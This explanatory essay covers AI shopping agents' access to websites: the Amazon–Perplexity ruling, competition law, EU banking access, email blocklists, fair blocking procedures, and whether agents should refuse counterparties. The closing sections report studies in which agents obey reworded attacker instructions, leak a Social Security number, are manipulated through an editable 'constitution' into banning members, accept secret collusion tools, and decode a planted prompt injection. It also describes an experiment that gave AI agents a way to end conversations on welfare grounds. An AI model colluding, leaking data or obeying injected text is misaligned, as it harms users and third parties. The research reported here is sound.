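The court took its definition of "access" from the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, where it means entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or database. The judges therefore had to work out who had entered Amazon's computers, and for that they followed the data. When a customer asks Comet's agent, which the court calls the Assistant, to find a product, this happens:

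1. The browser on her own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, as Amazon's expert conceded in the lower court, according to PPC Land. So Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers directly.

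The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

That left the possibility that Perplexity had entered through its tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive because they told the Assistant where to go. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not the same as gaining entry, and that it is the customer who enters, with the Assistant's help.

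This is the least secure step. If a locksmith tells a woman over the telephone how to open her own front door, it seems right to say that she is the one who goes in, but partly because the house is hers. The court reached its answer without deciding whether anyone had authorisation to be in the store with an agent. It distinguished *Power Ventures* on the ground that the judges in that earlier case had mostly analysed authorisation. Cooley adds that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

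The court was also cautious because the same statute defines both a crime and a civil wrong, so judges resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity. If Perplexity's access had been illegal, the customer who allowed it might have helped commit a crime, and the court doubted that Congress wanted that. It also rejected the claim under California's law, which defines access more broadly but still focuses on the person who gains access or causes it.

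Amazon also did poorly on harm, where it argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court found this rather abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. An injunction, on the other hand, would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

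### The limits of the ruling

The court limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled at a preliminary stage on one element of two statutes, and did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Smith also declined to say whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site. The reasoning depends on a customer who gives the orders, so it fits a more autonomous agent less well. If a customer told an agent in January to keep her kitchen stocked, and it chose and bought a pan in June, it would be a stretch to say that she had entered the shop that day.

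The route an agent's data takes may matter sooner than the agent's autonomy. Muse reaches a shop from a Meta cloud computer, the kind of direct connection that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) advises agent makers to avoid. The difference is trivial to the shopper, who wants the same pan and gives the same instruction either way. The delegation argument treats Muse and Perplexity's agent alike, but the August ruling helps Meta much less than it helps Perplexity.

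According to a footnote, the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access by contract, "via private terms of service for its users". Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points to the case of hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit on the anti-hacking statute, then lost in the lower court for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement. The parties settled with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

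Commenting on McCarthy's post about the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman brings up *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case in which ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy up scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, yet Ticketmaster still won against RMG on several theories. He sees no easy answer, because website operators need legal backing against hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they should.

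The court lifted an order against Perplexity but issued none against Amazon, so Amazon may still detect and block Comet or close the accounts of customers who use it. Any right for a customer's agent to enter the site would have to come from some other law.

### The case since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depends on a description of what those servers do.

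*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees "doing the tinkering", might be viable. The iPhone and iPad claims survived the order that Eslinger reported on 1 December, and they could test the limits of the ruling if the app's data takes a different route from the desktop browser's. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke Amazon's terms, or induced customers to break them, by sending Comet onto Amazon's site.

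### When competition law forbids a refusal

Competition law can force a firm to deal with someone it would rather refuse, but American courts rarely use it that way. The main case on such refusals is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), decided under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen lost after it stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner its lift tickets, even at full retail price. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of liability.

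The Ninth Circuit applied the exception narrowly in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). A monopolist's refusal is unlawful there if it ends a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, if its only conceivable purpose is to give up profit now to exclude competitors and earn more later, and if the firm already sells the same thing to similar customers. Even if the Federal Trade Commission proved that Amazon has a monopoly, an agent's maker would struggle to meet these conditions. Amazon objected to Comet from the outset and never agreed to deal with Muse, so it had no course of dealing to end. It can also point to its advertising income and security worries as other reasons for refusing.

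An agent's maker might argue instead that Amazon is refusing its own customers unless they give up a rival's product. The Supreme Court condemned similar conduct in *Lorain Journal* (1951), where a newspaper turned away advertisers who also bought time on a local radio station. But the comparison is loose, because Amazon's customers may use Muse anywhere else.

European law goes further. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The 1998 *Bronner* judgment, about a newspaper that wanted to use its rival's home delivery network, requires a dominant firm to grant access only if refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the firm asking, has no objective justification, and leaves that firm with no real substitute. Few agents refused by a shop could show all three.

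The EU's Court of Justice relaxed the test in February 2025. Google had kept an Enel group company's app for finding electric car chargers off Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that the company did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built the system for other firms' apps as well as its own. It was enough that access would make the app more attractive to users. Google could still refuse if the app would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or if connecting it was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to find a solution within a reasonable time, and could ask for a fair payment.

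This might help a shopping agent, because Amazon opened its store to outside sellers and so did not build the platform for itself alone. The agent's maker would first have to prove that Amazon is dominant. Amazon could then answer that it invited sellers and shoppers, not agents, and a court would have to decide how much that matters.

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids that step for a short list of very large services, including Amazon's marketplace. If a customer authorises a third party, Amazon must give it free, continuous access to the data she has provided or generated there. An agent could use this access to read her order history, but not to buy the pan.

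### Bank data

European banking already works roughly as the delegation argument recommends. Under the second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since January 2018, an EU bank's customer can authorise another firm to read their online payment account or start payments from it. The bank must give the firm access and may not require a contract first. It may refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

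The directive addresses many of Amazon's complaints about agents. The outside firm must be licensed or registered, carry insurance or a similar guarantee, and identify itself to the bank each time. It may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. If someone makes a payment the customer did not approve, the bank promptly refunds her and recovers the money from the outside firm if that firm was responsible.

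European lawmakers provisionally agreed on a replacement for the directive in November 2025, but the new rules will apply only after a transition period, so the directive still governs access for now. It covers an AI agent run by a licensed firm but not one that a customer has built for herself.

The United States has a similar right on paper. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their financial data, and the act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote detailed rules in October 2024. Banks sued at once, and the Bureau reversed its position under new leadership. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the Bureau from enforcing the rules while it reconsidered them.

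Banking is an easier case than shopping in one respect, because a bank earns little from advertisements on its account page and so loses less when customers stop looking at it. Banks mostly receive no fee for access under the European rules, and a shop under the same duty would ask how to fund its store if agents did the browsing. Under the rules, a regulator also decides which firms the banks have to admit. It can withdraw the licence of a firm that misbehaves, which shuts the firm out of every bank at once.

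## The view that refusals should follow shared rules

Supporters of shared rules for refusals want something like the European payment rules for agents. An operator could still refuse an agent, but only for reasons that many operators had agreed on in advance and on evidence that others could check. The refused agent's operator could appeal.

One argument for shared rules is that neither company is impartial, since Amazon sells a rival to Muse and Meta plans to earn fees from Muse's purchases. The shopper has less of a conflict of interest, but she cannot tell whether somebody has hijacked her agent.

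The other argument for shared rules is that they let shops pool evidence. Suppose a dishonest agent visits forty shops and costs each of them $500 before the shop notices. If each shop learns only from its own experience, they lose $20,000 in total. If they share reports and all block the agent after the third loss, they lose $1,500, plus any losses while the reports are on their way. But sharing also spreads mistakes. A wrong entry on a shared list shuts an honest agent out of all forty shops, instead of just the one that made the mistake. People who hold this view therefore care as much about appeals as about evidence.

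Supporters of shared rules differ on how far the rules should bind operators. Operators could share evidence but still decide for themselves which agents to refuse. That would help against fraud, but it would not have got Muse into Amazon's store, because a fraud list would not have addressed Amazon's worry about its advertising. Alternatively, operators could give up the right to refuse for any reason outside the rules. That would cover Amazon's block, but it would need a law or a contract behind it, as in banking.

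### Who can act

Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement for the open internet that they call polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain and none is in charge of the others. They arrive at it by asking who is able to act in each setting.

A company sets the rules for its own agents. In a marketplace, members can also bind each other by signing shared rules, for instance by promising to report incidents and to test their agents together. The marketplace operator can keep a log that nobody can alter undetected, in which each member signs the record of what its own agents did. A signature doesn't prove that the action happened, but it commits the member to that account, so a shop that accuses another firm's agent can cite the firm's own signed record.

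On the open internet, a firm can govern its own agents and refuse strangers, but anything more depends on other firms choosing to adopt the same standards. A participating agent has to connect to infrastructure that supports those standards, find other agents that use them, and check that they do. Joining is voluntary, but staying out becomes a disadvantage if enough participants deal only with agents that pass the check. Refusals then pressure firms to comply, as a regulator would elsewhere.

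Reid and colleagues list several gaps that no single organisation can close. Three of them bear on refusals:

- Nobody widely trusted issues identities to agents. The technical standards are mature, but a commercial platform has no incentive to vouch for agents it does not control, and people who run their own agents have no issuer at all. Nor is there a reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has stopped being valid.
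- As of August 2026, no working reputation system could both resist fake identities and correct for the tendency of language models to pass on praise more readily than criticism.
- When a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can halt it alone, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

The web once had a gap like the first. Let's Encrypt filled it by giving websites free, automated certificates, which made encrypted connections nearly universal. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none had taken on that role.

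### Identity, attribution and incident reports

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed plan for the missing parts. It compares training an agent to behave well with training drivers, and the systems it proposes with traffic lights and speed cameras. A refusal under shared rules would need at least three of these systems.

Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent. Without this link, an agent that a shop refuses can return under another name. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the names behind agents and release one when somebody has a legal claim, much as a vehicle registry holds the names behind number plates.

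An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent, the copy that runs for a particular user with its own history and tools. Two people can use the same product for very different purposes, and IDs let a shop refuse one customer's agent without refusing everyone's. IDs also help with attribution, which means tying an action to the agent and the person behind it. If an agent splits a harmful job among several helpers it creates, the ID can link them back to it. How detailed this attribution should be is an open question. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could tie every mouse click to an agent, and ask whether tying groups of actions would be enough.

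Incident reports supply the evidence. The company that runs an agent often cannot see what the agent did to somebody else's system. The system's owner can, and may be the only witness if the agent runs on a private computer. A reporting system has to collect reports, filter out false ones and get somebody to respond. Chan and colleagues found civil society groups running reporting schemes for AI, but no schemes that committed governments or companies to act on the reports.

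### How an email blocklist works

Email has had shared refusals for almost thirty years. The first public blocklist to use DNS, the internet's directory of names, appeared in 1997, and Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, counted more than 700 fifteen years later. One of the best known comes from Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation whose main list holds 30,000 to 40,000 entries. It works like this:

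1. Spamhaus researchers notice that an internet address is sending unsolicited bulk email, or is hosting something that helps spammers. They don't judge what the messages contain, only whether someone sent them in bulk to people who had not asked for them.
2. They add the address to the list and email the company that runs the network it belongs to. Anyone can look up the entry.
3. When a mail server receives a connection, it reverses the four numbers of the sender's address, adds the list's domain name and looks up the result in DNS. If an answer comes back in a set form, such as 127.0.0.2, the address is on the list. Spamhaus rebuilds the list every five minutes.
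4. The receiving server rejects the message, or counts the entry as one factor in a spam score. Its administrator chooses which.
5. The sender fixes the problem and asks its internet provider to request removal. The provider has to explain how the sender fixed it.

According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, removal is always free, and Spamhaus alone decides whether to grant it. So a sender that thinks the entry is wrong must first persuade its provider, which may have thousands of other customers, and cannot then appeal beyond Spamhaus.

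If a provider ignores its notices for long enough, Spamhaus may also list wider ranges of the provider's addresses or its whole network, including customers who never sent spam. This puts pressure on the provider but harms those customers.

Since 22 September 2016, Spamhaus has issued warnings as "informational" entries that block nothing. Spam Resource's *Spamhaus just woke up* (2022) describes companies that send email for others unexpectedly finding a dozen or more of these entries against their clients. Full listings would have made big internet providers reject the clients' mail. But Oracle's *Important updates regarding Spamhaus, an industry blocklist* told customers that some senders had been blocked without a warning first.

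### What went wrong

Lewis and Sergeant's guidance for people who run blocklists also describes how some operators misbehaved. Some made "spite listings" of people who had insulted them. Some demanded a fee or a charitable donation for removal, which Lewis and Sergeant thought came close to a protection racket. Others grew tired of running a list and shut it down by listing every address on the internet, so servers still using it rejected all their mail. Popular lists had tens of thousands of users, and few of them checked that the list still worked.

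A harder case arose in 2007, when Spamhaus asked nic.at, the registry for Austrian domain names, to cancel domains that criminals were using to imitate banks. The registry replied that Austrian law did not let it do so without proof that the owners had registered under false names. Spamhaus then put the registry's mail server on its blocklist for several days, accusing the registry of knowingly supporting spammers. Spamhaus may have been right about the domains, but the registry had sent no spam, and Spamhaus itself made the accusation, decided the case and set the penalty.

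### e360 v. Spamhaus

The leading American lawsuit began in 2006, after Spamhaus listed e360 Insight, an email marketing company near Chicago. The company and its owner, David Linhardt, sued for defamation and interference with existing and prospective business. Spamhaus first objected that an Illinois court had no power over a British organisation, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The judge entered a default judgment, which accepts the claims without a trial, and awarded $11,715,000 based on Linhardt's own sworn statement. He also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 or Linhardt as a source of spam. In 2007 the appeals court set aside the award and lifted the ban, as Leyden reported in *Court junks 11m judgment against Spamhaus*, but let the finding of liability stand.

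Back in the lower court, e360 only had to prove its losses. Its estimate rose to $135 million, then fell to $122 million just before trial and to $30 million in closing argument. The judge disbelieved most of this and awarded $27,002, of which $27,000 was one month's payments from three customers that e360 had lost. Hamilton (2011) explained for the appeals court in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* that the $27,000 was revenue, and that e360 had offered no evidence of how much of it would have been profit. The court cut the award to three dollars, one for each claim.

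The outcome is less reassuring for blocklist operators than the figure suggests, because the default meant that no court decided whether Spamhaus was right to list e360, or whether a wrong entry would make it liable. When Hamilton wrote that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", since internet providers did the blocking, he was explaining why its staff would not know how many messages had failed to arrive, not ruling on who was responsible.

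Lewis and Sergeant argue that a list operator publishes an opinion, and that a mail administrator who acts on it is responsible for the results. This seems right in principle, but the administrator probably never examined the list entry. A listed sender may find that the list's operator and the receivers blame each other.

### What a fair procedure would contain

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reported that these communities tended to punish rule-breakers in steps. In some Japanese villages, someone who broke the rules for common land might at first owe the patrol a little sake. If he kept breaking them, the village could cut off contact with him and eventually banish him.

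Ostrom's explanation is that people keep a rule if they believe most others do. When an offender receives a small penalty, he learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that the rule still holds. A heavy penalty for someone in unusual trouble causes resentment and makes him less likely to comply later. Ostrom also found that these communities had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and that the people who enforced the rules answered to those who lived under them.

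Her villagers knew each other and could not easily leave, whereas an agent can reappear under a new name unless identity binding prevents it. The steps still make sense for agents, because many offences will be accidents. Lewis and Sergeant's guidance supplies much of the rest, and together they suggest a procedure with six parts:

- Notice. The list's operator tells the agent's operator about an entry when it makes one, and the agent receives a message it can pass on when a shop refuses it.
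- Reason. The notice names the published rule that the agent broke. An operator that wants to list people who insult it would have to publish that as a rule.
- Evidence. The list's operator keeps a record of what it relied on and shows it to the accused. It may hold back details that would help others evade detection, as blocklists do with spam traps, the disguised mailboxes they use to catch spammers.
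- Graded steps. A warning comes first, then a limit on what the agent may do, then a block. An agent caught stealing can go straight to the last.
- Expiry. Entries lapse unless fresh evidence renews them. Lewis and Sergeant found that some automated lists made more errors as the last sighting of the offence got older.
- Appeal. Anyone the entry affects may appeal, free of charge, to a person who did not make it. Lewis and Sergeant ask for a reply within two days and insist on one within seven.

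Spamhaus does fairly well by this standard on notice, reason and graded steps, and badly on appeal.

### One wrongly blocked agent

The coffee-machine repair firm's buying agent comes from a software maker that gives all its customers' agents the same ID. Forty parts wholesalers share a list. Another of the maker's customers has started using its agent to keep scarce pumps from rivals by reserving them and letting the reservations lapse.

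On Monday three wholesalers report this, each attaching the signed requests it received. The list's operator checks that the wholesalers have different owners and sends the maker a warning with the evidence, but nothing changes yet for the repair firm.

By Wednesday the maker has not replied and the reservations have continued. The list's operator moves to the second step, which lets any agent with that ID buy parts but not reserve them. An hour later the repair firm's agent tries to reserve a pump for a job on Friday, and forty wholesalers refuse. The refusal message includes the entry's number, the rule, the expiry date and an address for appeals. The agent passes it to an employee, who appeals that afternoon and attaches receipts for sixty paid reservations. Each receipt carries a wholesaler's signature, which makes it harder to forge than a list of the firm's own orders.

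On Thursday morning a reviewer compares the two sets of records and asks the maker which account sent the bad requests. The maker answers this time, because other customers have been complaining too. The reviewer narrows the entry to that account, and the wholesalers' software fetches the change within minutes. The repair firm gets its pump in time for Friday. The limit on the offending account lasts thirty days and becomes a block if the account sends bad requests again. The list's operator also tells the maker to give each customer a separate ID, since the original mistake was to treat everyone with one ID as one agent.

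The firm lost less than a day. It would have lost more if the second step had been a full block, and it might have lost the job if the maker had stayed silent or the employee had been on holiday. Forty separate blocks would have required forty appeals, most of them to wholesalers with nobody assigned to read them.

### Who runs the list

Shared rules are fair only if the people who write them are fair. Large firms have the most evidence to contribute and the staff to sit on committees, so Amazon could easily end up deciding what goes on a list for online shopping. A private body may also be lenient with whoever pays it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and often did not check the policies it certified. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman that found sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

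As a partial safeguard, the non-profit Spamhaus alone decides what goes on its list, while a separate company, Spamhaus Technology, handles the data services that heavy users pay for. This protects the list from customers' influence but doesn't give the people on it a say. Ostrom found that in lasting commons, most people subject to the rules could take part in changing them. For agents, that would mean giving their makers and users, as well as shops, a say in the rules.

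Courts also offer some protection against unfair blocking. American law shields companies that provide filtering tools from some lawsuits, but in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) the Ninth Circuit held that this immunity does not cover blocking a rival for anticompetitive reasons. Malwarebytes's security software had flagged a competitor's programs as potentially unwanted.

### False reports and slow reviews

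A wholesaler that wanted a rival's agent out of the market could register dozens of agents and have each one file a complaint, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. If the wholesalers' list had counted agents, one owner with 88 agents could have supplied its three reports many times over.

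Identity binding solves the counting problem by tracing all 88 reports to one person. It doesn't stop three real firms from agreeing to lie, or a hijacked agent from filing a complaint in an honest firm's name. Chan and colleagues also expect agents to get better at writing convincing false reports, which attackers could use to distract investigators from real ones. So a reviewer has to check the records behind a report, and a firm that files false reports should lose the right to file any.

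Replacing the blocklist with a reputation score would create other problems. An agent's owner could raise its score with praise from fake customers, and an honest newcomer would start with no reputation. A blocklist is better for newcomers because it allows unknown agents by default, but that also makes it easier for a blocked agent to return under a new identity.

Speed is a harder problem. Two days is a reasonable wait for a company that sends newsletters, but too long for a traveller whose agent is trying to replace a cancelled flight. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that many lists remove an address as soon as anyone asks, "no questions asked", and relist it if the behaviour returns. This works for spam because detectors catch it again quickly and a few extra messages do little harm. The same policy would suit an agent that sends too many requests, but it would be reckless for one that has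 emptied somebody's account, because readmitting it by mistake even once could be very costly. In that case the block should stay during the review, and the shop could let the agent's user approve each order herself until it ends.

### Competition law on joint refusals

A shop that may lawfully refuse an agent on its own can break the law by agreeing with other shops to refuse it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have ruled some group boycotts illegal without considering whether they had any benefits.

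The closest precedent is a problem for supporters of shared rules. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It circulated cards identifying the shops that would not cooperate, and ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. In effect it had a shared blocklist with a rule, evidence and an appeal. In 1941 the Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful, and thought it would have been unlawful even if the copying itself was wrongful.

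In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), by contrast, a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. The Court added that the lack of a hearing did not affect that question.

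The fairness of the procedure therefore does not settle whether a joint refusal is legal. The power and purpose of the companies involved matter more. A list of agents that commit fraud would probably be legal if an independent body published it and left each shop to decide how to use it. A pact among the largest retailers to keep out agents that compare prices would face serious legal risk, even if it let agents appeal. The risk grows as operators commit more firmly to shared rules, but only binding rules would have stopped Amazon from refusing Muse for reasons of its own. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing the rules itself, as the EU did for banks.

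## The view that the agent itself should decide whom to deal with

Laws and shared lists can only cover misconduct that somebody has already thought of. Some people would therefore leave refusal to the agent. The model reading a counterparty's messages would decide in each exchange whether to continue.

### The case for the agent's judgment

Suppose five wholesalers' agents sell pumps in the same marketplace. One agent writes to the others that prices have been falling and that everyone could hold at $80 until spring. In the United States, agreeing to this would be a crime. None of the wholesalers has a rule about such messages, because none expected software to suggest fixing prices. The agent that wrote the message has a valid signature and a clean record, so no blocklist would stop it. The four agents that receive the message can still decline before any agreement exists.

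The wholesalers also have little incentive to write the missing rule, since they would profit from the higher price. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, makes a broader version of this point. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. AI agents could do that work instead, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

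An agent can also act when nobody is watching. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and its own cloud computer. One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's every message. After about an hour, they shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going, although nobody had told them to stop. An hour is a long time for software, and a person watching would have stopped them sooner. But people make mistakes too. In an earlier incident, the agents' owner thought they were stuck in a loop, panicked and took Flux down, when a user had been prompting them every few messages.

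The same study describes a scheme that an owner would be unlikely to foresee. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update on the social network Moltbook. The update contained encoded instructions telling any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside email address and spread a false story about an imminent data wipe. The agent decoded the text, recognised what the instructions would do to other agents, and declined to post it. It also declined when the researcher put the instructions in a picture.

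Well-behaved agents may most need to be able to refuse others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which selfish people exploit those whose AI is bound to cooperate. This need not happen if people can refuse to deal after seeing which AI the other side uses. In the model the person refuses, but her agent could do it for her.

### What developers tell their models about other agents

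Anthropic's constitution distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to, from everybody else in a conversation. If Claude negotiates for a buyer, the buyer is a principal but the seller's agent is not, even if that agent is another copy of Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to such agents as long as they are courteous, and to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. Claude need not follow these agents' instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial. If the seller's agent writes "send me your maximum budget", Claude should take this as information about what the seller wants.

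When one copy of Claude directs several others, it has the authority of an operator or user over them, but their replies are information, not instructions. A hijacked copy therefore gains no authority over the one directing it, though it can still mislead that copy.

Claude's constitution gives more guidance on distrusting a counterparty than on ending dealings with one. It says Claude should use context to decide how to treat other agents and, when something seems wrong, should prefer cautious steps, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, to drastic ones. Ideally, Claude should raise concerns or decline before starting a task, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation instead of stopping halfway.

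OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the order in an earlier version as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text. The Spec puts tool output in that last category, and a message from a stranger's agent will often reach the model as tool output. The message then has no authority unless somebody higher up grants it some. This determines whether the agent should obey the stranger, but not whether it should deal with the stranger at all, since it could bargain with a counterparty while treating every message from it as untrusted.

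Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The code puts certain absolute constraints first, then the operator's policies, then the user's preferences, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. A model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule should fail the task, so if a counterparty will sell only on terms the operator forbids, the model has to give up the deal. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that the models must communicate in ways humans can understand, which would presumably rule out a private code between agents.

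Microsoft has not settled how its draft code of conduct should apply when AI agents deal with each other. In its public consultation, the company asked, "How do multi-agent scenarios impact things?", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. It was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version for late 2026, which would guide models from 2027.

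Microsoft's draft leaves much less to the model's judgment than Anthropic's constitution does. The constitution lets Claude break off a negotiation because the other agent seems to have bad intentions. A model following Microsoft's draft has a clear reason to break off when a rule requires it, but the draft is less clear about what the model should do when the other agent seems dishonest without breaking a rule.

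### The agent's own welfare

The arguments so far concern what happens to people, but another is that an agent should be able to leave for its own sake. Anthropic acted on a version of this in August 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat app. The feature was meant for rare cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to redirect the user had failed, and Claude was not to use it if someone might be in immediate danger. The user could start a new conversation at once. Anthropic called this a low-cost step in case the welfare of models matters.

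The feature concerns human users, but the same reasoning would let an agent leave an abusive counterparty. It rests on four assumptions.

1. The agent has interests that matter for its own sake, so things can go badly for it.
2. What it tries to leave is what harms it. Training could make a model avoid abuse whether or not abuse is bad for the model.
3. Leaving helps. If the harm comes from processing an insult, it has already happened when the agent leaves, though leaving could prevent the next one.
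4. The benefit to the agent outweighs the cost to everyone else.

Developers disagree about the first assumption. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and wants Claude to be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing. Microsoft states in its draft that its models "are not conscious" and, as The Indian Express reports, rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare. Yet Microsoft also concedes that the science of AI consciousness is far from settled, which makes its denial hard to justify. Microsoft also believes that training a model to imitate conscious states makes the model harder to control. This is a better reason for its position, since it could be true whether or not any model is conscious.

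The argument can hold even if the first assumption is uncertain, because leaving can cause little loss to other people. Let *p* be the probability that the agent can be harmed, *h* the harm it avoids by leaving, and *c* the loss to other people. Leaving is worthwhile if *ph* is greater than *c*. In a chat app, *c* is a few seconds of an abusive user's time, so even a small *p* may be enough. In a negotiation between firms, *c* might be a $900 discount lost by a buyer who has abused nobody.

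If a seller's agent is abusive and the buyer's agent leaves, an employee or an ordinary order form could often finish the purchase. The welfare argument therefore supports letting an agent leave a conversation, but not letting it decide which firms its operator trades with. A competitor could exploit an agent's ability to leave by sending abuse on purpose to end a negotiation, but handing the exchange to an employee would deal with that too.

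### How agents use their discretion

Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, so what agents actually do matters more than the documents. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would refuse to join a scheme against other players. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game about harvesting apples beside a river that somebody had to keep clean. The experiment then went as follows:

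1. One agent received an offer of a secret tool, either a private message channel or private strategic hints. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others.
2. The agent could refuse without a penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner.
3. The partner received an invitation and could also refuse.
4. The tool worked only if both had agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Claude also refused every invitation. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints, they picked Claude as their partner 97% and 95% of the time, so only 3% and 5% of their offers led to an alliance. This is the best evidence for trusting agents to refuse, since one model's consistent refusals stopped nearly every scheme that reached it.

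But the refusals depended heavily on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Claude also refused tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms, so its refusal of every unfair tool may partly reflect a general reluctance. Under the neutral wording, both Claude and Qwen accepted harmless tools less often than collusive ones.

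An attacker can word a request so that the agent doesn't recognize it as harmful. The wholesaler's agent in the pump example might describe its price-fixing proposal as a way to "keep the market stable". Shapira and colleagues saw the same weakness when a stranger asked an agent called Jarvis for the Social Security number in an email. Jarvis refused, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included.

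Agents also influence each other's refusals, for better and worse. Two agents called Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, received the same request from a researcher to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. Doug's warning improved Mira's judgment, but Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might well have complied again the next week.

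Ash's judgment was easier to manipulate. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document, which the researcher could edit at any time. He later added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. He also added a list of banned members with invented offences, and Ash removed them from the server. Ash also shared the document with Jarvis without being asked. An attacker who gains control of an agent with the power to exclude people can use that power against anyone.

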